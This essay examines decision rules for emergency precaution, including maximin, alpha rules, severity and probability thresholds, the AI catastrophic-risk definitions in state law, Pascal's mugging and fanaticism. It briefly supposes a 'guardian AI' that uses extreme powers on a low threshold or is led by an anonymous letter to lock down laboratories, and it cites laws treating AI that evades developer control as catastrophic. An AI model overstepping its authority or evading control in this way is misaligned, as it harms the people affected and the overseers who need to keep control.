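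Maximin is also sensitive to how the official describes the outcomes. In the table, a seizure always prevents 90 percent of the deaths. Suppose instead that it prevents all of them nine times in ten and none the tenth time. The average is unchanged, but the worst outcome of a seizure is now a million deaths plus the cost of the seizure. If the other responses can fail in the same way, maximin selects doing nothing, which has the same worst-case death toll but costs nothing.

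The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accepts a result of this kind. In his example a lake is dying, and scientists disagree about whether iron acetate would save it, make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or fail. The chemical would also harm animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst outcome is therefore −17 if the lake is treated and −12 if it is not, so maximin favors leaving it alone. Hansson considers this the precautionary choice, though many people who want to protect lakes would not.

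A related rule, minimax regret, gives the opposite answer for the lake. An option's regret is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome the decision-maker could have achieved in the same circumstances, and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Treating the lake has a maximum regret of 5, while leaving it alone has a maximum regret of 7. With the table's figures for the laboratory example, minimax regret also selects lockdown, which has a maximum regret of 20,000 against 30,100 for seizure. But if the lockdown cost 30,000 instead of 20,000, minimax regret would select seizure, while maximin would keep selecting lockdown until its cost passed 50,100.

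### Gardiner's conditions

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, tried to identify the cases in which maximin is reasonable. He took his conditions from John Rawls, who had used the rule in his theory of justice. There are four:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or any estimates are extremely unreliable.
- The decision-makers care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
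- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that nobody could accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Lockdown fails the second condition. If the signal is false, choosing seizure instead would avoid harm equal to 19,900 deaths, and no government should be indifferent to that. Lockdown probably fails the third condition too, since a government that finds 100,100 deaths unacceptable can hardly accept 70,000. Gardiner's version of the rule therefore does not recommend lockdown.

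Gardiner's rule would recommend a seizure if lockdown were not an option and a seizure prevented every death. The harm would then be at most the equivalent of 100 deaths. A milder response could avoid no more than that harm, and would risk half a million deaths or more. Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, for which people pay a small premium to rule out ruin. In both cases, the precaution imposes a small burden and works very well. In the altered laboratory case, seizure is better than inspection at any probability above about 1 in 5,000, so an official hardly needs an estimate. Most cases that meet the rule's conditions have a break-even probability so low that any realistic threat exceeds it.

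*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single rule can capture what careful people do. Its example is navigation, where sailors rely on various habits that nobody can rank from weak to strong. The objection is fair for ordinary prudence, but a government that writes an emergency power into law still has to state a condition for using it, and a court could at least check a case against Gardiner's list.

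### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes precautionary principles in general but defends two narrow ones. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues for one of them, taking precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to grasp how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians put off precautions that impose costs now but bring benefits long after they leave office. And some catastrophes involve uncertainty rather than risk, meaning that their probabilities are unknown.

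The mildest version of the principle has officials count the full expected loss from a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. A stricter version adds a margin to that loss, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the average loss from fire. The strictest version has officials base their decision on the worst case when they have no probabilities to use.

A margin lowers the thresholds without removing them. If a government counts each death in a pandemic twice but the harm from its own responses once, the probability at which lockdown becomes better than seizure falls by half, from 39.8 to 19.9 percent. The government would have to count each pandemic death about forty times before a one percent chance justified the lockdown. The mild versions also require some estimate of the probability, so they cannot replace the arithmetic, only correct a bias in it.

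Sunstein's other rule, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, is more useful to an official who has no probability estimate. Under this rule, officials should be willing to pay something now to keep their choices open when a loss would be permanent and they expect to learn more later. Economists compare this to buying a financial option, in which an investor pays a small fee for the right to buy a share later at a fixed price and uses that right only if the price turns out to be favorable.

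In the laboratory example, the option could be an inspection. Suppose it reliably shows whether the threat is real, early enough for a later lockdown to work as well as an immediate one. If the government inspects first and locks down only if it finds the pathogen, the harm is 1 if the signal is false and at most 70,001 if the threat is real. The harm from an immediate lockdown is 20,000 if the signal is false and 70,000 if the threat is real. Inspecting first therefore avoids a needless lockdown while adding harm equivalent to one death, which is worthwhile at almost any probability. Strict maximin nevertheless rules out inspecting first, because the worst outcome is worse by one.

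Keeping options open is less valuable when waiting is dangerous. If waiting for an inspection allowed 50,000 more people to die in a real outbreak, inspecting first would be better than an immediate lockdown only if the probability of an outbreak were below about 29 percent. The response may also be irreversible. Nobody can undo an invasion or give a wrongly detained person back the lost months, which is a reason to keep the option of not acting. The principle therefore favors reversible responses, such as holding a shipment for a week or freezing a bank account, over emergency powers with permanent effects.

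### Farber's alpha rule

Farber's proposal lies between maximin and ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Decision-makers answer three questions. What is the best outcome plausible enough to consider? What is the worst? And how pessimistic should they be in balancing the two? The last answer is a number between 0 and 1, written α (alpha), and the score of an option is

α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome

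The rule considers only the worst outcome when α = 1, which makes it the same as maximin, and only the best outcome when α = 0. Suppose one model predicts $1 billion of harm from a new technology, another predicts $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. An official with an α of 0.7 would treat the technology as causing $7.3 billion of harm.

With α at 0.3, seizing the laboratory scores 30,100 and lockdown 35,000, so seizure is better. With α at 0.5, the scores are 50,100 and 45,000, so lockdown is better. Two officials who agree on every fact about the laboratory can therefore disagree about the response only because one is more pessimistic. Farber considers it an advantage that the rule makes this disagreement explicit. Politicians and voters can understand the three questions, whereas in a technical model the same judgement may be hidden in an expert's assumptions. A central agency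 could also recommend values of α so that every department is equally pessimistic.

The laboratory example shows a weakness in the rule. The choice switches from seizure to lockdown at an α of 0.398, which is also the incremental break-even probability, because α takes the place of the probability in the calculation when a decision has only two possible outcomes. But α expresses an attitude, so it doesn't change with the evidence as a probability should. If an agency fixes α at 0.5, every signal it judges plausible leads to a lockdown, and better evidence makes no difference once a signal has passed that test. The decision then depends entirely on what counts as "plausible" in Farber's second question.

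In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak (2023) separates two reasons for this kind of pessimism. One is ambiguity-aversion, in which people who cannot assign sharp probabilities decide as if the probabilities were unfavorable. The other is risk-avoidance, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for precaution. The difference matters when designing a trigger because caution based on ambiguity should fade as investigators learn more, whereas risk-avoidance is a settled policy about how much worse a catastrophe is than a false alarm.

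### Does precaution forbid every response?

All of these rules compare one option with another, but Cheney's rule and popular versions of the precautionary principle direct officials to prevent a danger without considering what dangers the prevention will create. Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong principle of this kind "leads in no direction at all", because both regulating and not regulating create risks. A government required to avoid every risk could neither regulate nor refrain from regulating.

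The one-percent doctrine runs into this problem when officials apply it to their own responses. In November 2001, treating a one percent chance of a plot as a certainty might have meant bombing Pakistan's nuclear sites. But there was surely at least a one percent chance that the bombing would start a nuclear war, or bring down Pakistan's government and leave its nuclear weapons unguarded. Officials would have had to treat that disaster as certain too, so the doctrine would have both required the attack and forbidden it.

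The contradiction remains even if the two dangers are not equally likely. If the attack removed a one percent chance of a nuclear explosion and created a five percent chance of an equally bad one, the country would face five times the risk. An official who treats both explosions as certain could not see the difference.

Neil Manson, another philosopher, made the objection more general. As Turner and Hartzell explain, he divided every precautionary principle into three parts: a kind of damage, a standard of knowledge about whether an activity will cause it, and a remedy. Cheney's rule has the same three parts, with a one percent chance as its standard of knowledge. Manson mainly criticized what he called the catastrophe principle, in which the damage is catastrophic and the standard of knowledge is mere possibility.

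He compared that principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. The classic reply is that there may be a different god, who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Anyone who acts on mere possibilities has to consider both gods, so the wager gives them no reason to choose belief over unbelief. In the same way, burning fossil fuel might end in human extinction, but banning it might cause an economic collapse that leads to nuclear war. People can imagine some way for any remedy to end in catastrophe.

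Cheney's rule is partly protected from this argument because most such stories have a probability well below one percent. Freezing a charity's bank account or questioning two scientists has almost no chance of destroying a city, so the rule can recommend these steps without contradicting itself. The rule does contradict itself when the response is large enough to be a serious danger itself, as a war is. The argument is therefore much stronger against the full-response claim than against the low-threshold claim.

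### Replies to the objection

Defenders of precaution have answered mainly by narrowing the principle, and most now require a threat to be plausible before the principle applies. Hopster lists several names for this requirement, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement" and the "de minimis" test, after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The requirement rules out Manson's more fanciful scenarios, as long as officials apply it equally to the threat and to the dangers of the response.

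Deciding how much evidence makes a threat plausible is harder. David Resnik, who proposed taking "reasonable measures" against plausible and serious threats, asks for scientific arguments such as a precedent or a good analogy. He does not treat plausibility as a probability. Turner and Hartzell point out that if the standard is very low, every activity counts as threatening harm, but if it is high, the principle no longer applies where the science is uncertain, which is the situation it was meant for.

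Another reply is to restrict the principle to catastrophes. This resolves many conflicts, because most responses to a catastrophic threat have only ordinary side effects. Longer airport queues may cause some extra road deaths, but they do not threaten a city, so an official can accept the smaller harm to prevent the larger one. The restriction does not help in cases like the attack on Pakistan, where both acting and not acting could lead to catastrophe.

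For those cases, the natural step is to compare the worst outcome of acting with the worst outcome of not acting. Suppose someone warns that a raid on the laboratory could itself cause an outbreak that kills two million people. The worst outcome of a seizure is now twice as bad as the worst outcome of doing nothing, so maximin rejects the seizure. The comparison gives an answer, so precaution no longer forbids everything. But the answer depends on the most frightening scenario anyone has thought of, and a critic of lockdowns could reverse it again by describing a famine. When acting and not acting could each plausibly lead to a catastrophe of similar size, choosing between them requires a judgement about which catastrophe is more likely, even one as rough as "ten times more likely".

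The most practical reply is to rule out precautions that are too burdensome. The governments at Rio did this when they limited their promise to cost-effective measures, and Resnik adds that a response should be proportional to the threat. In the laboratory example, an inspection easily meets these requirements, but a lockdown based on a single unverified report does not.

This reply creates a problem, however, because calling a precaution affordable implies that some precautions would be too expensive even if they made catastrophe less likely. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) proved several impossibility results for two plausible formulations of precaution as a decision rule. They indicate that such a rule is hard to combine with any willingness to trade catastrophic risk against ordinary goods. People who think that no amount of ordinary good can make up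 for a greater risk of catastrophe may accept this. But a government makes such trades every year, because it has to run hospitals and schools as well as prevent disasters, and it needs at least a rough idea of the probability to make them well.

### Terrorism, climate change and the neglect of probability

Sunstein argues that many people feel guided by a general rule of precaution, even though it gives so little guidance, because they notice some dangers and overlook others. In *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change* (2005), he argues that Europeans and Americans are cautious about different dangers, contrary to the common view that only Europeans are cautious. In the early 2000s the United States was very cautious about terrorism and abandoned waste dumps, and much less so about climate change, indoor air pollution and obesity. Over Iraq, the American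 and British governments followed "a kind of Precautionary Principle", while France and Germany wanted clearer proof of danger. Over climate change, the positions of America and Europe were reversed. In a 2007 article, Sunstein added that the Iraq war had by then cost the United States more than the expected cost of joining the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

Part of the difference may be reasonable. Cutting emissions would have been unusually expensive for the United States, and most of the benefits would have come later. But Sunstein also thinks the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, played a large role. Americans had watched the attacks of 11 September on television, and climate change had produced nothing similar. He presents this as a hypothesis, since little research had compared attitudes to risk across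 countries.

Experiments on individuals support the idea that people judge a harm more likely when it is easy to imagine. In one that Sunstein describes, students read about an invented illness, Hyposcenia-B, that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. After imagining three weeks with the disease, the students who had read about the easily imagined symptoms thought themselves much more likely to catch it than the other group did.

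Availability distorts people's estimates of a probability. In what Sunstein calls probability neglect, people focus on how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider its probability, even when they know it. He cites a 2001 study in which the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students to imagine an experiment with either a 1 or a 99 percent chance of an unpleasant result. For some students the result was losing $20, and for others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The researchers asked how much each student would pay to avoid that result.

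| Unpleasant result | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Among students who faced a loss of money, the median payment to avoid it rose eighteenfold as the probability went from one percent to near certainty. Among those who faced a shock, it rose by less than half. They would pay 70 percent as much to avoid a one percent chance of a shock as to avoid a nearly certain one, which is close to the one-percent doctrine's rule of treating a one percent chance as a certainty.

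The payments were hypothetical, and students choosing how to avoid a brief shock are in a very different situation from officials deciding how to prevent a nuclear attack. Some of the $7 may also have been a sensible price for not having to worry. Still, the pattern suggests that people are least sensitive to probability when the outcome is frightening, and emergency thresholds apply only to frightening outcomes. Officials should set the threshold before they are briefed about a nuclear bomb in a city, because just after the briefing they will be in a poor position to decide how likely the threat must be to justify acting.

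## Setting how severe a threat must be and how much severity may count

A severity threshold is easier to set in advance than a probability threshold, because people can agree on how many deaths count as an emergency without knowing how likely any particular attack is. Ordinary law handles harms below the threshold, however likely they are. The weight given to severity also needs an upper limit, because otherwise a large enough imagined loss can justify emergency action at any probability, however small.

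### From fifty deaths to a billion

The newest legal definitions of catastrophe come from American state laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. California passed the first, SB 53, in September 2025. The act, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will, in a single incident, materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

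New York's RAISE Act at first set the figure at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026. The amended text from the New York State Senate uses California's definition, in which the number is 50. Illinois followed in July with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical". The sixteen findings at the start of California's act do not explain the choice of 50.

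Fifty is a low threshold. A gas attack like the one on the Tokyo subway in 1995, which killed about a dozen people, could meet it through injuries alone if an AI had given expert help. An AI system that stole $1 billion in cryptocurrency by itself would meet the definition without hurting anyone. A low threshold suits the state laws because they give officials only mild powers. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, presents the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. If a guardian AI's emergency clause used the same definition, the AI could use its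 most extreme powers against a theft.

AI companies have sometimes used larger figures. A 2023 policy from the AI company Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examines this policy and objects that nobody had rigorously justified such numbers, and that a developer could argue for a higher number to escape stricter rules. Officials who want emergency powers have an incentive to argue for a lower one.

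The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a far higher threshold in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper that considers measures as extreme as worldwide surveillance. He defined "civilizational devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (1.2 billion out of eight billion people) or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. Neither the Second World War, which killed about 3 percent of humanity, nor a nuclear explosion in one city would meet this threshold. An emergency clause that used it would therefore not have covered the threat that worried Cheney in November 2001.

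The right severity threshold depends on what it allows officials to do. In the laboratory example, suppose the threat is certain and each response has the same cost and effectiveness as before. Seizure is then better than inspection only if more than about 250 lives are at stake, and lockdown is better than seizure only if more than 398,000 are. A single threshold for all three responses would be too low for lockdown or too high for inspection.

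### Setting severity and probability together

Those minimums rise as the threat becomes less likely. At a one percent chance they are a hundred times higher, about 25,000 lives for seizure and 39.8 million for lockdown. A death toll is therefore little help in judging whether a response is justified without an estimate of the threat's probability.

Safety engineers set the two together by drawing frequency-number curves. The horizontal axis is the number of people an accident could kill, and the vertical axis is how often accidents at least that deadly may happen. The regulator draws a line that slopes downwards, so deadlier accidents must be rarer. If a plant's estimated risk is above the line, its operator has to make it safer before going ahead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how several industries use such limits and proposes adapting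 them to AI.

The slope of the line expresses a judgement about large accidents. If the tolerated frequency falls tenfold whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold, the expected number of deaths is the same everywhere on the line. The Dutch nuclear industry uses a steeper line, on which the frequency falls a hundredfold:

| Deaths in one accident | Highest tolerated frequency | Expected deaths per year |
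|---|---|---|
| 10 | once in 100,000 years | 0.0001 |
| 100 | once in 10 million years | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | once in 1 billion years | 0.000001 |

On this line, a death in an accident that kills 1,000 people counts a hundred times as much as a death in one that kills ten. Regulators have reason to be especially averse to large accidents, which can overwhelm hospitals and empty whole towns. But the line becomes useless if a regulator extends it to pandemics, because nobody could show that a laboratory was safe enough to meet it. A pathogen release that kills a million people would be tolerable only once in a quadrillion years, about 70,000 times the age of the universe.

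Regulators also set different limits on the risk of deadly accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million per year, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion per year, in Swiss rules on tunnels and fixed installations. Some of this gap may reflect how useful each activity is and how cheaply operators can make it safer. But most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have calculated them by comparing costs and benefits.

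Using the Swiss line as a trigger for emergency powers would also let officials act against almost anything. A very strict safety limit makes companies very careful because it restricts the risk they may impose on other people, whereas a trigger determines when officials may impose burdens on other people. A trigger should still follow the line's downward slope, since larger threats justify action at lower probabilities, but officials should not copy the numbers.

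### The thresholds proposed for AI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk from their models would be intolerable. Companies have mostly used capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, such as giving usable instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold would instead set the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, because a model can have a dangerous ability and still cause little harm if few people want to misuse it or if society is well defended. But they think current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

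They also point out that a company that fixes its threshold in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But the company then has a reason to produce low estimates. An agency that needs a high estimate to obtain emergency powers has the opposite bias, so an outside check on its estimates is at least as important.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring developers to show that their risks are below limits set by a regulator. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons made with AI and for a widespread loss of control over AI systems, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

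These limits become stricter as the harms get worse, but the table gives no time period and no number of deaths. A chance of 1 in 100,000 per year is very different from the same chance per model when companies release dozens of models. The same limit also covers outcomes of very different sizes. A 1 in 100,000 chance means ten expected deaths if a million lives are at stake and 80,000 if all eight billion are. A regulator would have to add a time period and a level of harm before anyone could use the numbers as thresholds.

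The following year, in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) proposed a much broader range of severe harms that can make a risk intolerable, including discrimination, economic disruption and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". They worry that a focus on spectacular attacks leads companies to neglect damage that builds up slowly. That is a good reason for companies and regulators to monitor such damage, but this definition of severe harm would be dangerous in an emergency clause, because almost any successful political or religious movement alters values in ways that some people do not welcome.

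Raman and colleagues advise comparing each risk with what would happen without the model and leaving a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds soon rather than exact ones later, but they don't set red lines themselves.

Progress since then has been limited. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and reports on a workshop with 22 experts. The review finds that existing thresholds and red lines are still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. For example, "meaningful uplift" refers to how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon, but it does not specify how much help is too much. The American state laws give figures for deaths and damage, but their only guide to probability is the qualitative phrase "foreseeable and material".

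Workshop participants also noted that better numbers are hard to get, partly because analysts can model only some of the ways a catastrophe might happen. The analysts' totals may therefore be closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. Such totals are adequate for comparing two safety measures, but a threshold meant to guarantee safety needs an estimate of how bad the risk could be. Analysts also cannot check their models against past AI catastrophes, because there have been none. Participants thought combining several weak sources of evidence might at least give the right order of magnitude. That would be enough for some decisions, such as whether to seize the laboratory in the earlier example.

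### When the stakes have no upper limit

The next table shows why there should be an upper limit on severity as well as a lower one. It repeats the incremental break-even calculation from the laboratory example with more lives at stake. It also adds a national lockdown that does as much harm as a million deaths and prevents 96 percent of the loss, one percentage point more than the regional lockdown. Each figure is the lowest probability at which a response is better than the next milder one.

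| Lives at stake | Seizure over inspection | Regional lockdown over seizure | National over regional lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 4,000 | 39.8% | never |
| 100 million | 1 in 400,000 | 0.4% | 98% |
| 8 billion | 1 in 32 million | 0.005% | 1.2% |
| 10^16 | 1 in 40 trillion | 4 in 100 billion | 1 in 100 million |

The last row includes people who have not yet been born. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives, or ten million billion. Human extinction would prevent all of them. He considered this figure conservative because people might also settle other planets.

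With 10^16 lives at stake, a chance of 4 in 100 billion is enough to justify locking down a region. No investigator could show that the chance of an extinction-level pathogen in a particular laboratory is lower than that, so officials could lock down the region around any laboratory they chose. The same reasoning supports the national lockdown at 1 in 100 million, and harsher measures at only slightly higher probabilities.

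A severity clause can give officials unlimited power even if everyone applies it honestly. Even if the law reserves emergency powers for threats to human survival, officials who count every future life only have to describe some path, however unlikely, from the thing they want to stop to human extinction. Decision theorists call this fanaticism, meaning that a tiny probability of an enormous stake outweighs every ordinary consideration.

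Manson's point about remedies applies here too, since a national lockdown has its own tiny chance of ending in extinction. The calculation should include that chance, but including it wouldn't restore a sensible limit, because the decision would then depend on whether the chance is, say, 3 or 5 in a billion, which nobody can estimate. The lockdown's certain harm to people alive today would hardly affect the result.

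### Pascal's mugging

The best-known example of fanaticism began as a problem about how to build an AI. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens that, unless he is paid, he will use magical powers to simulate and kill a number of people too large to write out in ordinary digits. The threat is almost certainly a lie. But even if the chance that it is true is only one in a trillion trillion, the expected number of deaths is enormous, so anyone who simply minimizes expected loss will pay.

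Yudkowsky would not have paid the mugger and assumed that his readers would not either, but he worried that an AI might. Under one standard theoretical proposal, an AI gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability. But a short formula can describe an enormous number, so a mugger can increase the threatened harm much faster than the AI's probability for the threat falls. Yudkowsky did not know how to specify a reasoning system that would refuse for the right reasons.

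A guardian AI that compares expected losses would have the same weakness. Suppose it receives an anonymous letter claiming that a laboratory's pathogen will end the human race. The letter contains almost no evidence, but it raises the stakes in the calculation from a million lives to 10^16, so the probability needed for a lockdown falls about ten billionfold. A business rival could close any laboratory by sending such a letter.

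The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability assigned to a threat should fall as the claimed number of victims grows. Very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of a trillion others, so someone who claims to be is correspondingly less likely to be telling the truth. If the probability falls at least as fast as the number of victims rises, the mugger gains nothing by making a larger threat. This is a sensible way to treat strangers with extravagant stories. Yudkowsky later objected that a strict version could prevent an AI from believing in a vast danger even with overwhelming evidence for it, which would be a serious fault in a guardian. The suggestion also gives little protection against claims about pandemics or nuclear war, where the number of possible victims is large but the danger is real.

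### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another remedy is a probability floor, below which officials treat a threat as impossible. The French naturalist Buffon proposed a floor of 1 in 10,000 in 1777. He estimated that a healthy 56-year-old man has about that chance of dying within the next day. Since such men do not worry about it, he concluded that people can treat any lower probability as zero.

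Buffon's floor of 1 in 10,000 would stop the anonymous letter from justifying action, but it is too high for cheap precautions. With a million lives at stake, an inspection is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 500,000, yet the floor would forbid it at any probability below 1 in 10,000. The floor would also rule out any spending on asteroid defense if the yearly chance of a catastrophic strike is about 1 in 250,000.

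In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton defended a much lower floor, about 1 in 2 quadrillion, and thought people could set it where they liked. Monton's floor allows every reasonable precaution, but it does almost nothing to limit emergency powers, because a probability of 4 in 100 billion is about 80,000 times higher than that floor.

A floor between these two would still have a serious flaw because it would not limit the response to threats just above it. Suppose officials adopt Buffon's figure and continue to count 10^16 future lives. At 1 in 10,000, preventing one more percentage point of the loss would justify harm equal to 10 billion deaths, which is more than the number of people alive. Officials would ignore a threat just below the floor and do almost anything about one just above it, as in Cheney's full-response claim but with a threshold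 of 1 in 10,000 instead of one percent.

Officials can also move a threat across the floor by describing it differently. A 1 in 5,000 chance that a laboratory will release a pathogen is above Buffon's floor, but if officials count three equally likely strains separately, each has a 1 in 15,000 chance and falls below it. American regulators of rocket launches faced a similar choice about how to group risks. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A law with a floor needs a rule for which events officials must count as one threat. Even then, many separate threats below the floor can add up to a large danger.

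### Capping the stakes

The government could instead cap the loss that counts in the calculation. A cap of eight billion lives, roughly the number of people now alive, would exclude future generations. It would keep the threshold for the regional lockdown at or above 0.005 percent, or 1 in 20,000, and the threshold for the national lockdown at or above 1.2 percent. Without the cap, the national lockdown could go ahead at a probability of 1 in 100 million.

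The cap can also be worked out from the lowest probability at which a legislature is willing to allow a power. Rearranging the incremental break-even formula gives

L_max = (C₂ − C₁) / ((e₂ − e₁) × p_min)

where L_max is the cap and p_min is the lowest acceptable probability. If the legislature never wants a regional lockdown at less than one percent, it has to cap the loss at 39.8 million lives.

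Suppose there is good evidence of a 1 in 1,000 chance that the laboratory's pathogen would kill everyone. Under that cap, officials could seize the laboratory but not lock down the region, although a lockdown would save 400,000 more lives on average than seizing the laboratory and do additional harm equivalent to only 19,900 deaths. Ruling out the lockdown would therefore cause a net loss equivalent to about 380,000 lives on average. A legislature might accept that loss if it thinks that most such estimates will be wrong or that officials will abuse the power, but it should not do so merely because the probability is small.

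A cap also produces odd priorities. With the limit at 39.8 million, officials would treat a threat to 40 million people as seriously as an equally likely threat to all of humanity. They would even put the smaller threat first if it were slightly more likely. A government can avoid most of this problem by using the cap only to decide which powers are available, and the uncapped loss to decide which threat to investigate first. Future generations could also count in full when a government decides how much to spend on vaccines or asteroid detection, because those programs do not take away anyone's liberty.

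### Accepting fanaticism

Some philosophers think fanaticism is correct, or at least less bad than the alternatives. Hayden Wilkinson defends this view in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). His main example is a choice between a donation that will almost certainly save one life and a donation to speculative physics research with a minuscule chance of making an astronomical number of happy lives possible. He accepts that the research is better if the number of lives is large enough, however small the chance.

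The strongest support for this view comes from a series of small trades. A response with a 99.9 percent chance of saving a billion lives looks better than one that is certain to save a million. A third response, with 99.9 percent of the second's chance of success and a thousand times as many lives at stake, looks better still. After about 13,800 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is only 1 in a million. If each step was an improvement, the last response must be better than the first. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that at some step a tiny loss of probability outweighed any possible gain in lives.

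In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas prove that every theory has one of three unattractive implications. A reckless theory implies that we should give up a sure good, however large, for a tiny chance of something vastly better. A timid theory implies that we should sometimes turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A theory can avoid both only by denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Capping the stakes makes a theory timid, and counting future lives without limit makes it reckless.

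But the proof is about which prospects are better, while a legislature has to decide what officials may do. Someone who agrees with Wilkinson can still oppose a reckless emergency law because the officials who apply it will make mistakes. If one in a thousand of their estimates is badly wrong, an estimate of 4 in 100 billion is much more likely to come from an error than from a real danger of that size. Officials would then impose lockdowns mainly in response to their own errors, which people who care about 10^16 future lives have no reason to want.

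A timid law is therefore better for emergency powers, even though it will sometimes forbid the right response. Capping severity at the number of people now alive is easier to defend than capping it at 39.8 million, because the higher cap counts every living person equally. But it would still allow a regional lockdown on a 1 in 20,000 chance of extinction. A government that cannot tell such a chance from 1 in 20 million should not be able to impose that lockdown based on an estimate alone.

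## Testing the evidence and counting false alarms

A probability estimate can come from thousands of measurements or from one person's impression, and the number looks the same in both cases. An official needs to know how somebody arrived at the estimate and how often similar estimates have been right before comparing it with a threshold.

### What a "one percent" rests on

Suppose a factory tests 10,000 smoke alarms and 100 fail. The failure rate is one percent, and a statistician can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is between about 0.8 and 1.2 percent. More tests would narrow the range. Astronomers can estimate the risk of asteroid strikes in a similar way because they can count asteroids.

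Nobody could have done this for the threat Cheney was discussing. Waldron writes in the London Review of Books that, apart from Mahmood's meeting with bin Laden, American intelligence had a report from a Libyan informant that UTN had once offered to help Libya build nuclear weapons. "One percent" meant that the chance was small but worth worrying about. If Cheney had said "one in a thousand", nobody in the room could have shown he was wrong.

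Even a long record of harmless cases gives limited reassurance. Suppose investigators have checked 300 suspicious laboratories and found nothing dangerous. If one percent of such laboratories were dangerous, the investigators would have had only a 5 percent chance of finding none, so they can be fairly confident that the rate is below one percent. But they cannot tell whether it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. They would need about 12,000 harmless cases to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 4,000, the threshold for a seizure in the laboratory example.

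An estimate that depends on a single informant is much weaker. Before the Iraq war, an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. American analysts relied mainly on this engineer, code-named Curveball, for the claim, although the CIA could not question him until a year after the invasion. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the claim to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made it up.

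The value of an informant's report depends on how much more likely he is to make it if it is true than if it is false. An engineer who had worked on mobile weapons laboratories might well describe them to the Germans, but so might an engineer who had never seen one and wanted asylum. If both are equally likely to tell the story, hearing it should not change anyone's estimate of whether the laboratories exist, however detailed the story is.

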